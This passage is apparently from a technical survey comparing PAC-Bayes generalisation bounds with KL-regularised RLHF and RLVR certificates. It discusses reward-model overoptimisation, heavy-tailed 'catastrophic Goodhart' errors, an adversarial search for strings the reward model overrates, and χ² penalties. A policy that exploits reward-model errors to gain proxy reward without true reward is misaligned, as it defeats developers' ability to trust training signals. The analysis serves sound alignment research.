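*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that proposes features a reward model may be wrongly rewarding. It keeps a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model's choice contradicts a clear human preference and changing the feature changes the reward as predicted. Because this rule relies on human preferences, it can catch errors that a second reward model would share, but it cannot catch a preference for confident answers if the human judges have the same preference.

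### Are the errors mostly systematic?

In the invented example, the total overestimate is 0.31. The labellers' biases account for 0.12 of it, or 39%. The reward models' shared errors account for another 0.09, but some of that may be systematic and some may come from responses rare in the training data. The systematic share could therefore be anywhere from 39% to 68%. Narrowing the range would require retraining the reward models on much larger sets of comparisons to see how much of the 0.09 disappears. None of the experiments above measures every row of the table for a single policy, so none gives a systematic share.

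The share of a reward model's error that more data would remove depends on the policy. Suppose labellers overrate every confident response by 0.1, and the reference policy writes confident responses half the time. The reward model also overrates one hesitant response by 1 because no comparison included it, and the reference policy writes that response with probability one in a million. On the reference policy's outputs, the average overestimate is 0.05, and almost all of it is systematic. A policy that writes only confident responses needs a KL divergence of about 0.7 nats from the reference policy, and its average overestimate is 0.1, all of it systematic. A policy that always writes the rare response needs 13.8 nats, and its overestimate is 1, all of it due to missing data.

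The evidence suggests that some reward-model errors are systematic, but not that most are. Current reward models have biases that may well persist with more of the same data, but overoptimisation also occurs when labels are perfect and the only problems are limited data, limited models and unfamiliar responses. In the experiments with artificial true rewards, more comparisons clearly helped, though with diminishing returns.

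The contrast with PAC-Bayes would hold even if all of the reward model's errors came from chance, because the errors stay fixed while the policy trains. How much of the error comes from each source matters when developers decide whether to pay next for more comparisons from the same labellers, for different labellers, or for comparisons of the current policy's outputs.

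## Which PAC-Bayes conclusions hold for RLHF

Some PAC-Bayes conclusions also hold for RLHF. Each conclusion depends on particular steps of the proof, and a few of those steps work just as well when the errors are fixed rather than random.

### "A policy close to the reference cannot be badly wrong"

In PAC-Bayes, a posterior near the prior has a small gap between its sample loss and its true loss. The matching claim for RLHF is that a policy with a small policy KL cannot have a large average overestimate. If the errors have Gaussian-like tails, the average overestimate is at most m + σ√(2·KL), where m is the reference policy's average error. This bound approaches m as the KL goes to zero, so the claim holds apart from m.

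*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much this depends on the tails. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Their Theorem 1 concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the first is below ε. To construct it, choose a number c and a threshold t larger than c. Scale up the probabilities of all outcomes above t until they total c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. The outcomes above t now contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about

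(c/t) · log(1/P(e > t)),

where P(e > t) is the original probability of an outcome above t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. The increase in the mean stays at c or more.

The table compares two error distributions, with c = 10. The error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the power law and e^(−t) in the exponential distribution.

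| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

The average error rises by about 15 in the power-law column and by about 10 in the exponential column, whatever the threshold. In the last row, the power-law policy behaves like the reference policy in all but one response in 10,000. The error in that one response is so large that it accounts for most of the average.

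Theorem 2 shows that if the error has light tails, bounding the KL bounds the mean error, which returns to its original value as the KL goes to zero. The theorem covers exponential tails, which are too heavy for the σ√(2·KL) bound. For an exponential error with an original mean of 1, the largest possible mean is about 8.1 at a KL of 5 nats and 24.2 at 20 nats, so it grows almost in proportion to the KL instead of its square root.

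Theorem 3 extends the first result from distributions over numbers to language models. A language model generates a response token by token, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore multiply the probability of each whole response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then find next-token probabilities that produce exactly this distribution. Because the factor depends only on the reward, the divergence between the original and new policies' response distributions equals the divergence between their reward distributions.

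With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β, however large. That average is Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy, so the RLHF objective has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when the proxy reward becomes arbitrarily high but the true reward is no better than the reference policy's. The proxy reward is then badly wrong, but the policy's responses need not be much worse than before. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in their average to √(KL/2), which is 0.035 for the power-law policy in the last row. The average true reward could fall far only if the true reward had a heavy tail of its own, for instance because a few very rare responses do enormous damage.

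Light tails limit the overestimate, but they do not ensure that optimisation improves the responses. By Theorem 4, if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. (The formal statement omits independence, but Kwa and colleagues require it in their discussion.) For Gaussian rewards and errors, this happens because the weight exp(r̂/β) is the product of exp(r*/β) and exp(e/β), and under independence the second factor does not affect the distribution of r*. The policy therefore gains as much true reward as it would from training on r* with the same β, though it ends up further from the reference policy.

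Independence is a strong assumption, and an error that averages zero at every level of true reward is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true rewards follow a standard Gaussian. Responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 receive a Gaussian error with standard deviation 2, and all other responses receive exact scores. Nearly all the highest scores then go to responses from the middle range. As one selects for higher and higher scores, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the argument is the same.)

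Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, are heavy-tailed. They used a chat model to write 16,000 short texts, and the larger reward model's scores for these looked roughly Gaussian. So did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail.

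Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a method developed for attacking language models. The best string scored 2.24, compared with a baseline of 0.33, but the chat model's probability of writing it is only about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and would gain only 0.019 in average reward. (The paper reports 0.026, which does not match its own inputs.) That gain is far too small to justify such a large KL divergence.

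These measurements are somewhat reassuring about two reward models, but they describe the tails of r̂, while the theorems concern the tails of r̂ − r*. Kwa and colleagues argue that heavy-tailed errors would probably show up in r̂, because they could stay hidden only if the true reward cancelled them. They also searched only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. A PAC-Bayes learner who counts misclassified emails does not need to check for heavy tails, because every loss is 0 or 1 by definition.

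A developer can rule out heavy tails by using a bounded reward. Every reward model with a limited input length is already bounded, because it has finitely many possible inputs, but the bound may be too large to matter. Clipping the reward lowers the bound but can introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose reward stops falling beyond a certain loss, so it has no reason to avoid even larger losses.

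Bounded rewards alone give only a weak bound at the KL divergences that RLHF policies usually reach. If true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, and σ = 1 satisfies the tail condition. The overestimate can then exceed m by at most 0.2 at 0.02 nats, but this limit rises to 1 at 0.5 nats. For a useful bound at 5 or 10 nats, the developer needs to know that errors are usually much smaller than the reward scale and that large ones are extremely rare.

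Theorems 1 and 3 show that bad policies exist very near the reference policy, but they do not show that PPO will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL would both keep growing during training. Heavy tails were also not needed for overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the proxy reward's errors in those experiments depended on the true reward.

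### "The bound covers every policy at once"

This conclusion holds because, as in the PAC-Bayes proof, the change of measure applies to every policy at once. The values of m and σ depend on the reference policy and the two reward functions, not on the trained policy. The inequality therefore covers policies from PPO and best-of-n selection, and even a policy chosen because the reward model overrates it.

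This is useful when a developer saves many versions of a policy during training. Someone who picks the best of 50 versions by their average scores on a small sample has to allow for luck, as with the random spam filters. The bound on the overestimate does not depend on the number of versions. With m = 0 and σ = 0.1, it is 0.14 for any version with a KL of 1 nat and 0.32 for any with a KL of 5 nats. If the developer estimated m and σ from a sample, those estimates might be wrong, but that risk does not grow with the number of versions.

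The bound must allow for the worst policy at each KL from the reference policy. Suppose one policy always writes a correct proof that the reference policy would write once in a million attempts. Another always writes equally rare nonsense, which the reward model overrates by 1. Both policies are 13.8 nats from the reference, so they have the same bound, although only the second has a misleading score. A developer therefore cannot use the bound to choose between policies with the same KL.

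The bound covers all policies, but only for a given distribution of prompts and a given reward model. If the developer retrains the reward model, m and σ change, and every policy needs a new bound.

### "Any starting distribution is valid"

A poor prior makes a PAC-Bayes bound looser, but the learner can calculate by how much. Suppose a prior gives the best of three spam filters a probability of only 0.03. If the learner chooses that filter, the KL term is log(1/0.03), or about 3.5 nats. With 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, this term raises the bound's allowance for luck from 0.020 to 0.024.

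Suppose the reference policy for the question about the sky is poor. It writes the one-line answer with probability 0.02, the short explanation with probability 0.03 and the misleading essay with probability 0.95. Its average proxy reward is 0.88 and its average true reward is 0.32, so m is 0.56. A policy identical to this reference has a policy KL of zero and an overestimate of 0.56. The inequality is valid for any reference policy, and here it limits the overestimate to m. But the developer cannot see m, so the conclusion does not give the developer a guarantee.

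One can avoid m by asking only how much the policy improves on the reference. Subtracting the reference policy's averages from both sides gives

E_π[r*] − E_ref[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] − σ√(2·KL),

where E_ref is the average under the reference policy. If people have already judged the reference policy good enough, this may be all the developer needs. It does not remove the dependence on the starting distribution, though, because σ describes the spread of the errors on the reference policy's responses.

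Switching to a reference policy from a different model family while keeping the old reward model has the same drawback as resetting the reference during training. The policy KL restarts at zero, but the reward model may make larger errors on the new model's responses.

Many theoretical guarantees for RLHF avoid this problem by assuming that the comparisons come from the reference policy. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows what this requires when there are several references. Suppose the penalty is a weighted average of the KL divergences from K reference policies, with weights α₁, …, α_K that add up to 1. Apart from a constant, it equals the KL divergence from a single combined policy, whose probability for each response is proportional to

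π₁(y|x)^α₁ · π₂(y|x)^α₂ · … · π_K(y|x)^α_K.

If two equally weighted references give a response probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million, the combined policy gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000 before rescaling. The combined policy never produces a response that either reference gives zero probability. The guarantee assumes that the comparisons are between responses drawn from this combined policy, so a developer who adds a reference would need comparisons drawn from the new combined policy, or some other reason to trust the reward model on its responses.

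### "More data justifies a weaker penalty"

In PAC-Bayes, a larger sample justifies a larger λ, and so a smaller β = 1/λ. Whether the same holds for RLHF depends on which data the developer adds.

The inequality for fixed errors gives a way to choose β. Suppose the errors are Gaussian under the reference policy, with mean m and standard deviation σ. Setting λ = 1/β in the Donsker-Varadhan inequality gives

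E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − σ²/(2β) − m.

The first two terms on the right are the RLHF objective. The third corresponds to λ/(8n) in Catoni's bound, but it depends on the size of the reward model's errors instead of the sample size. For a policy with a KL of K nats, the bound is tightest at β = σ/√(2K). The table assumes a KL of 5 nats, a starting σ of 0.1, and a chance-error variance inversely proportional to the number of comparisons.

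| What the developer adds | σ afterwards | Best β |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| 100 times as many prompts | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| 100 times as many comparisons, if all the error is due to chance | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 100 times as many comparisons, if half the squared error is systematic | 0.071 | 0.022 |

The conclusion therefore holds only for the part of the error that the new data removes. In the last row, collecting more comparisons would never justify a β below about 0.022. These figures are the best case for collecting more comparisons, because the calculation assumes that errors shrink at the same rate on common and rare responses.

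In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) bound the gap between a trained policy and the best policy at a rate of n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training prompts. Their analysis assumes that the true reward is available for every response to those prompts, so the bound does not cover errors from a separate reward model.

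The proof uses algorithmic stability. If replacing one training prompt barely changes the policy's performance on any prompt, average performance on the training prompts is a good estimate of performance on new ones. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features of the prompt and response. They also assume that the features of any new case are almost a combination of those seen in training, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n (feature coverage). The bound then does not depend directly on the number of features. The same rate holds for gradient ascent, an idealised training algorithm, after about n² steps. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the gap fell roughly as predicted.

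Another of their theorems relies on the assumption that rewards are exact. If the prompts reveal every direction in the feature space, then above a certain number of prompts the correct reward parameters are, with high probability, the only solution to the training problem in the region they study. A finite sample can identify the parameters exactly because the rewards contain no errors. If a developer used a proxy reward that was linear in the same features, the same proof would show that the policy approaches the optimum for the proxy.

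Training on more prompts helps with unseen prompts. Li and colleagues rescale the reward so that the KL coefficient is 1. A weaker penalty then corresponds to larger rewards and a looser bound, which more prompts can tighten. They present their result as evidence for why RLHF generalises, which is reasonable if "generalises" means that performance under the training reward carries over to new prompts. They warn that using the bounds in safety-critical settings without allowing for errors in the reward could lead people to underestimate the risks.

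### "KL at least controls errors from finite preference data"

PAC-Bayes is about errors from finite samples. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL penalty is too weak even when every error in the reward model comes from having too few comparisons, and none from raters' shared biases. They assume that the class of reward functions contains the true one and that the log odds of people's preferences equal the differences in true rewards.

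In their example, a single prompt has four possible answers, and the reference policy's probabilities depend on the number of comparisons, n. The policy writes a safe answer half the time, each of two rare answers, A and B, with probability 1/(2n), and a poor answer the rest of the time. There are only two candidate reward functions, and both give the safe answer 0.5 and the poor answer 0. The true one gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse.

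With 1,000 comparisons between pairs of answers from the reference policy, there is about a 14% chance that neither A nor B appears. In that case, the developer cannot use the data to distinguish the two reward functions and may end up with the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies and a policy trained with an additional χ² penalty, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Penalty | β | Probability of the safe answer | Probability of B | Average true reward |
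|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| KL | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| KL and χ² | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

A policy that always gave the safe answer would earn 0.50. With the KL penalty at β = 0.05, nearly all the probability goes to an answer that the reference policy writes once in 2,000 attempts and that appears in no comparison. A larger β mostly fixes this, but Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which the better answer leads by only a small margin and a large β prevents the policy from learning it. No single β works well for both prompts. In their construction, for any β, the loss relative to a policy that the data cover well is, with constant probability, at least a constant divided by log n, where n is the number of comparisons. With χ² regularisation, the loss is at most of order 1/√n. Halving the χ² bound requires four times as many comparisons,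 while halving the KL bound requires squaring the number of comparisons.

The difference comes from what preference data can guarantee. Fitting a reward model to comparisons of the reference policy's responses controls its mean squared error on those responses. Let ε be the root-mean-square error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument behind the coverage coefficient C, the overestimate is at most C·ε, and C² = 1 + χ². A χ² penalty with coefficient β therefore gives

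E_π[r̂ − r*] − β·χ² ≤ C·ε − β·(C² − 1) ≤ ε²/(4β) + β.

The second inequality holds for every possible C because a quadratic in C eventually exceeds a linear term. With β = ε/2, the right side is ε, so the overestimate exceeds the penalty by at most ε for every policy at once, and ε shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. This is close to the guarantee that the KL term provides in PAC-Bayes.

The KL penalty gives no such limit. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates a response by 1, and the reference policy produces that response once in a million attempts. At β = 0.01, the KL penalty for always producing it is 0.14, far less than the excess reward of 1, while the χ² penalty is about 10,000. The KL penalty is small because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, but the damage from a rare error can grow with the ratio itself.

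KL is sufficient in PAC-Bayes because the learner tests every hypothesis on all n cases, so even a hypothesis with a tiny prior probability has a chance error of only about 1/√n. The earlier example in which every rater scored every response had the same property. In ordinary preference data, a rare response may appear in no comparisons, so the error in its learned reward can be as large as the reward scale allows.

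Huang and colleagues turn the idea into a training method, χPO, by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, treating β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward of each response. χPO uses β·(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)) instead, which corresponds to penalising both χ² (defined with an extra factor of ½) and KL. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to about e^(R/β) under KL alone.

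Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's true reward comes within C·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) of any comparison policy's, up to constants, where C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The learned policy can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover many others in the class poorly. The proof requires the class to contain the optimal regularised policy. The constants include e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the theorem is better evidence about how fast the error shrinks with more data than about how many comparisons a developer needs. They also prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if people's preferences do not follow from any reward function, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

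The χPO paper also compared χPO with DPO on summarising online posts, using a 1-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4o judged each method's summaries against a baseline. The figures are win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
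| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which Huang and colleagues describe as a standard setting for DPO, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or weaker penalties. Some of that advantage is expected, since adding χ² makes the penalty stronger at the same β, and the χPO policy did stay closer to the reference. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is much less sensitive to a badly chosen β, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO. It also used real preference data, so it cannot show how much of DPO's decline came from having too few comparisons.

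*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves a result more favourable to KL. For small enough ε, learning a policy within ε of the optimum takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, rather than the usual 1/ε² for such problems. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would then take 10 times as much data instead of 100 times. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so the dependence on ε cannot be improved.

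The optimum here is the maximum of E_π[r*] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with the penalty included. This is what makes the faster rate possible. As shown earlier for the proxy reward, any policy's shortfall on this objective is β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. If the reward model's errors are small compared with β, that shortfall is approximately

Var(e)/(2β),

where Var(e) is the variance of the errors under the optimal policy. The variance of chance errors falls as 1/n, and so does the shortfall. The average true reward, however, changes in proportion to the errors themselves, which fall only as 1/√n. For example, let β = 0.5, and let the errors and the true reward have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The shortfall on the regularised objective is about 0.01, while the true reward could change by about 0.04. With 100 times as much data, these fall to 0.0001 and 0.004.

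*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives both rates, 1/n for the regularised objective and 1/√n for the true reward. Even the 1/√n rate applies only to the gap between the learned policy and the policy that the same penalty would produce if the true reward were known. The latter policy may be far from the best. In the sky example, training on the true reward with β = 1 gives an average true reward of 0.69, while always writing the short explanation would earn 0.90.

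These results also assume good coverage. The guarantee in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* requires at least on the order of D²/β² samples, however large an error the developer will accept, where D is a coverage coefficient for the reference policy. With D = 1,000 and β = 0.1, D²/β² is 100 million. The paper on multiple references assumes bounded rewards and a finite class of reward functions that includes the true one. It also assumes that no policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference makes any response more than C_max times as likely as the reference does.

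That last assumption can be strong even when the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. For example, a policy could write a response 1% of the time that the reference writes once in a billion attempts, and otherwise follow the reference. The KL would be only 0.15 nats, but the response would be 10 million times as likely. For a language model with many very rare responses, C_max would be enormous. In the four-answer example, always writing B makes it 2n times as likely. Because C_max multiplies 1/n in the bound, more data would not help there.

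Even with good coverage, the guarantee is weak. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1, C_max = 10, 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, the bound of order 1/n does not fall to 0.1 until there are about 69 million comparisons.

The favourable results do not contradict Huang and colleagues. A KL penalty controls errors from finite preference data if the comparisons cover every response the policy might come to favour. Huang and colleagues study data without that coverage, and they measure success by the true reward without subtracting a penalty.

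### Verdicts and conditions

| Conclusion from PAC-Bayes | Does it hold for RLHF? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A policy close to the reference cannot be badly wrong | Yes for light-tailed errors, no for heavy-tailed ones | The reference policy's own average error, m, must be small. If all the developer knows is that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL must be well below half a nat. |
| The bound covers every policy at once | Yes | The prompts, reward model and reference policy must stay the same. Policies with equal KL get equal bounds. |
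| Any starting distribution is valid | No | The reward model's errors must be small on the reference policy's responses. For measuring improvement over the reference, only their spread matters. |
| More data justifies a weaker penalty | Partly | The new data must reduce the error in question. More prompts do not make the reward model more accurate. |
| KL controls errors from finite preference data | Only with good coverage | The comparisons must cover the responses that the policy may come to favour. A χ² penalty works under weaker coverage. |

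## Certificates when a program can score every output

A certificate is a lower bound on expected reward that a developer can compute and rely on. It must be a number, hold with a stated probability, rest on assumptions the developer can check or arrange, and improve on what was known without data. The inequality with m + σ√(2·KL) does not give a number because m and σ depend on the unobserved true reward. The guarantee for χPO does not give one either, because it leaves constants unspecified.

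A useful certificate is more likely when a program can score every output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model, for example by running unit tests on generated code or comparing a final answer with the known solution. If the program scores outputs correctly, the recorded reward is the true reward, and only sampling error remains to be bounded. PAC-Bayes can bound that error, but the bound is useful only if the PAC-Bayes KL is small compared with the number of prompts, and a language model's billions of weights can make this KL large.

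### Charging for the length of a description

One way to keep the KL small is to choose a prior that favours weights with short descriptions, and then train a model that compresses well. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used this approach in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. Their bounds concern how well a model predicts text outside its training data.

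The compression has to be extreme. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, reduces the number of trained parameters by freezing each large weight matrix and training two thin matrices whose product is added to it. Lotfi and colleagues got a vacuous bound with LoRA alone on how often the model's first guess at the next token is wrong. They got a non-vacuous bound with SubLoRA, which generates the entries of the thin matrices from a much shorter list of trained numbers. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers tune the amount of compression to balance the model's fit against its compressed size.

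Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, extended the method to RLVR and report the first non-vacuous bounds for it on a model with billions of parameters. Let h be an update to the base model's weights, and let |h| be the number of bits in its compressed description. The developer draws n prompts, samples k responses to each, and scores them all between 0 and 1. R̂(h) is the average score on this sample, and R(h) is the average over all prompts and responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update h satisfies

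R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − (1 + 1/√k) · √( [ |h| ln 2 + 2 ln |h| + ln(2/δ) ] / (2n) ).

The prior gives an update a probability of roughly 2^(−|h|), so each extra bit halves it. Strictly, the prior uses the length of the shortest program that produces h, which nobody can compute. An actual compressed file is at least that long, apart from small corrections, so using its length instead makes the bound looser but still valid. The term 2 ln |h| accounts for marking where the description ends.

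The proof is shorter than the general one. For a single update h fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says the chance that the sample average is too high by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Zhu and colleagues set this bound equal to (δ/2) · P(h), where P(h) is the update's prior probability, and solve for t to get that update's limit. These probabilities sum to at most δ/2, so the chance that at least one update exceeds its limit is at most δ/2. The other half of δ covers the randomness of the responses, where nk draws reduce the limit to t/√k.

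The term ln(1/P(h)) in this bound is the PAC-Bayes KL for a single update. If an update takes 100 bits to describe and there are 10,000 prompts, many responses to each and δ = 0.05, the bound's margin is about 0.064. For an update 14,796 times as long, the margin is about 7, which is vacuous on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues report that factor of 14,796 between ordinary LoRA adapters and their own compressed ones.

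### Turning random decoding into a fixed function

Lotfi and colleagues could score a model on a document directly because the probability a model assigns to a text is fixed. In RLVR, the model samples its responses randomly. The proof has to cover every possible update at once, including those nobody trained, so each update needs a definite result on the same random draw.

Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds Gumbel noise to scores and picks the highest total. London and Sandler used the same trick for their decision rules. Zhu and colleagues take the model's log-probabilities for the next token as the scores, and draw the noise for every token at every position before the model writes anything. Once the noise is known, the response depends only on the prompt and the weights.

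If the three responses about the sky are single tokens, the noise might be 0.1 for the one-line answer, 0.2 for the short explanation and 0.9 for the essay. The reference policy's totals are then −0.59, −0.72 and −1.40, so it writes the one-line answer. The policy that writes the essay half the time has totals of −1.51, −1.00 and 0.21, so it writes the essay. The prompt and noise together determine each policy's response. Since the noise distribution doesn't depend on the weights, the prompt and noise can serve as the random sample.

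### Fitting the update into a kilobyte

With 500,000 prompts and many responses to each, an allowance of 0.1 leaves room for about 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. Ordinary LoRA is far too large for this. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA's smallest setting trains about 3 million numbers on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Even at one bit per number, that would require an allowance of 1.44.

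Morris and colleagues' alternative, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V are the truncated singular value decomposition of W, which keeps only its strongest components. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, and several weight matrices can share them, so an adapter can have as few as one trained number.

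Such small adapters work well with reinforcement learning. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training 13 numbers raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training 196 numbers raised it to 53.2%, and training all the weights raised it to 55.2%. Small adapters did much worse when trained to imitate written solutions. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation forces a model to store every detail of a solution, relevant or not, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per response. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that a small adapter could match the accuracy of a model trained with reinforcement learning, after learning from that model's outputs on 100 problems. That adapter had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model. For a model with billions of parameters, that is millions of numbers, which is too many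 for this bound.

Zhu and colleagues start from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and train in three stages:

1. They train a "teacher" with RLVR, using an ordinary LoRA adapter that is much too large for the bound.
2. They train a "student" with a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate the teacher. The student writes responses, and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal at every token. This is easier to learn from than one score per response.
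3. They round each of the student's trained numbers to one of five levels and compress the result.

The student has 16 trained numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. For mathematics, the rounded numbers compress to 7,642 bits. Listing the five levels takes another 80 bits, and 4 bits record how many levels the researchers chose from a list of ten options, for a total of 7,726 bits. The base model and the random matrices add no bits because they are the same for every update and the researchers fixed them in advance.

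The theorem places no conditions on how the update was produced, so the teacher can be any size as long as the final student is small. Training a TinyLoRA adapter directly with RLVR, without a teacher, lowered the bound by 15 percentage points on average. With the smallest ordinary LoRA in place of TinyLoRA, the bound was vacuous at every level of rounding.

### The bounds in four domains

The checkers returned 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. In mathematics and general knowledge, the final answer had to match the known one. Programs had to pass unit tests. In Text-to-SQL, where the model turns a question into a database query, the query had to return the same result as the reference. Scoring every prompt would have taken tens of millions of responses, so the researchers scored 64 responses to each of 4,096 prompts drawn from the training set and added a term of 0.022 for this extra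 sampling. (Their summary gives 14,096 prompts, but 4,096 reproduces the gaps they report.) The last column below follows from the theorem with δ = 0.05.

| Domain | Prompts | Compressed update, in bits | Allowance subtracted from the student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
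| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

These allowances agree with the gap of 6 to 11 percentage points that Zhu and colleagues report between the student's accuracy and the bound. The Text-to-SQL update is the longest of the four but has the smallest allowance, because it has about five times as many prompts as the others.

Any accuracy above zero would technically be non-vacuous, but a developer who already has the base model needs more than that. The bounds exceed the base model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 points. The gain was largest in Text-to-SQL, where the base model solved about 4% of the tasks, the student solved 64%, and the bound was 56%. (These three figures come from a separate calculation based on a three-level score, so the gap is a little wider than in the table.)

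The compressed students kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary LoRA training, and the loss from distillation and rounding was 6 to 11 points in every domain except Text-to-SQL. This theorem certifies the student, not the more accurate teacher, so a developer who deploys the teacher has no certificate from it.

### Where the policy KL went

This bound uses the PAC-Bayes KL, which measures the length of the weight update's description, and does not include the policy KL. For the mathematics student, the PAC-Bayes KL is about 5,370 nats. That is hundreds of times larger than the 5 or 20 nats in the RLHF examples, but the bound is still useful because it divides the KL by twice the number of prompts, about 913,000.

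Zhu and colleagues trained the teacher without a KL penalty. Their second stage uses a KL divergence to pull the student toward the teacher, not the base model, and this term doesn't enter the bound. Adding a KL penalty to the teacher's training would have affected the certificate only through the student's accuracy and compressed size. An update that takes few bits to describe can change the outputs a lot, as in the example of the 8-bit adapter, and the theorem still holds. A fully fine-tuned model that stays within 1 nat of the reference policy gets a vacuous bound if its update takes millions of bits to describe.

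### Compression or a fresh test

An easier way to certify a finished model is to test it on prompts that played no part in training. The model is then a single hypothesis fixed before the sample is drawn, so the bound needs no complexity term. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for use in new domains. With 4,096 fresh prompts, 64 responses to each and δ = 0.05, its allowance is 0.024, much smaller than any in the table. The bound applies equally well to the teacher.

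Each training stage ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so one run through both stages used at most 25,600 prompts. That is under 6% of even the smallest dataset, which left fresh prompts available for testing. When a developer has unused prompts, a test on them is the better certificate. The compression bound is more useful when every prompt has gone into training. It also helps explain why the model generalises, since an update of less than a kilobyte is too small to store the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems.

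### Assumptions behind the certificate

The bound requires the prior to be independent of the sample. The prior includes the base model, because an update's description is meaningless without it. The general-knowledge data include public test sets such as MMLU. If Qwen3.5-4B saw these questions during pretraining, it could be more accurate on them than on new questions, and the bound would not account for the difference. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that Qwen models saw problems similar to those in their experiments. That would violate the requirement only if the problems were identical, because a prior may depend on the distribution. A developer can meet the requirement by using prompts written after the base model's release.

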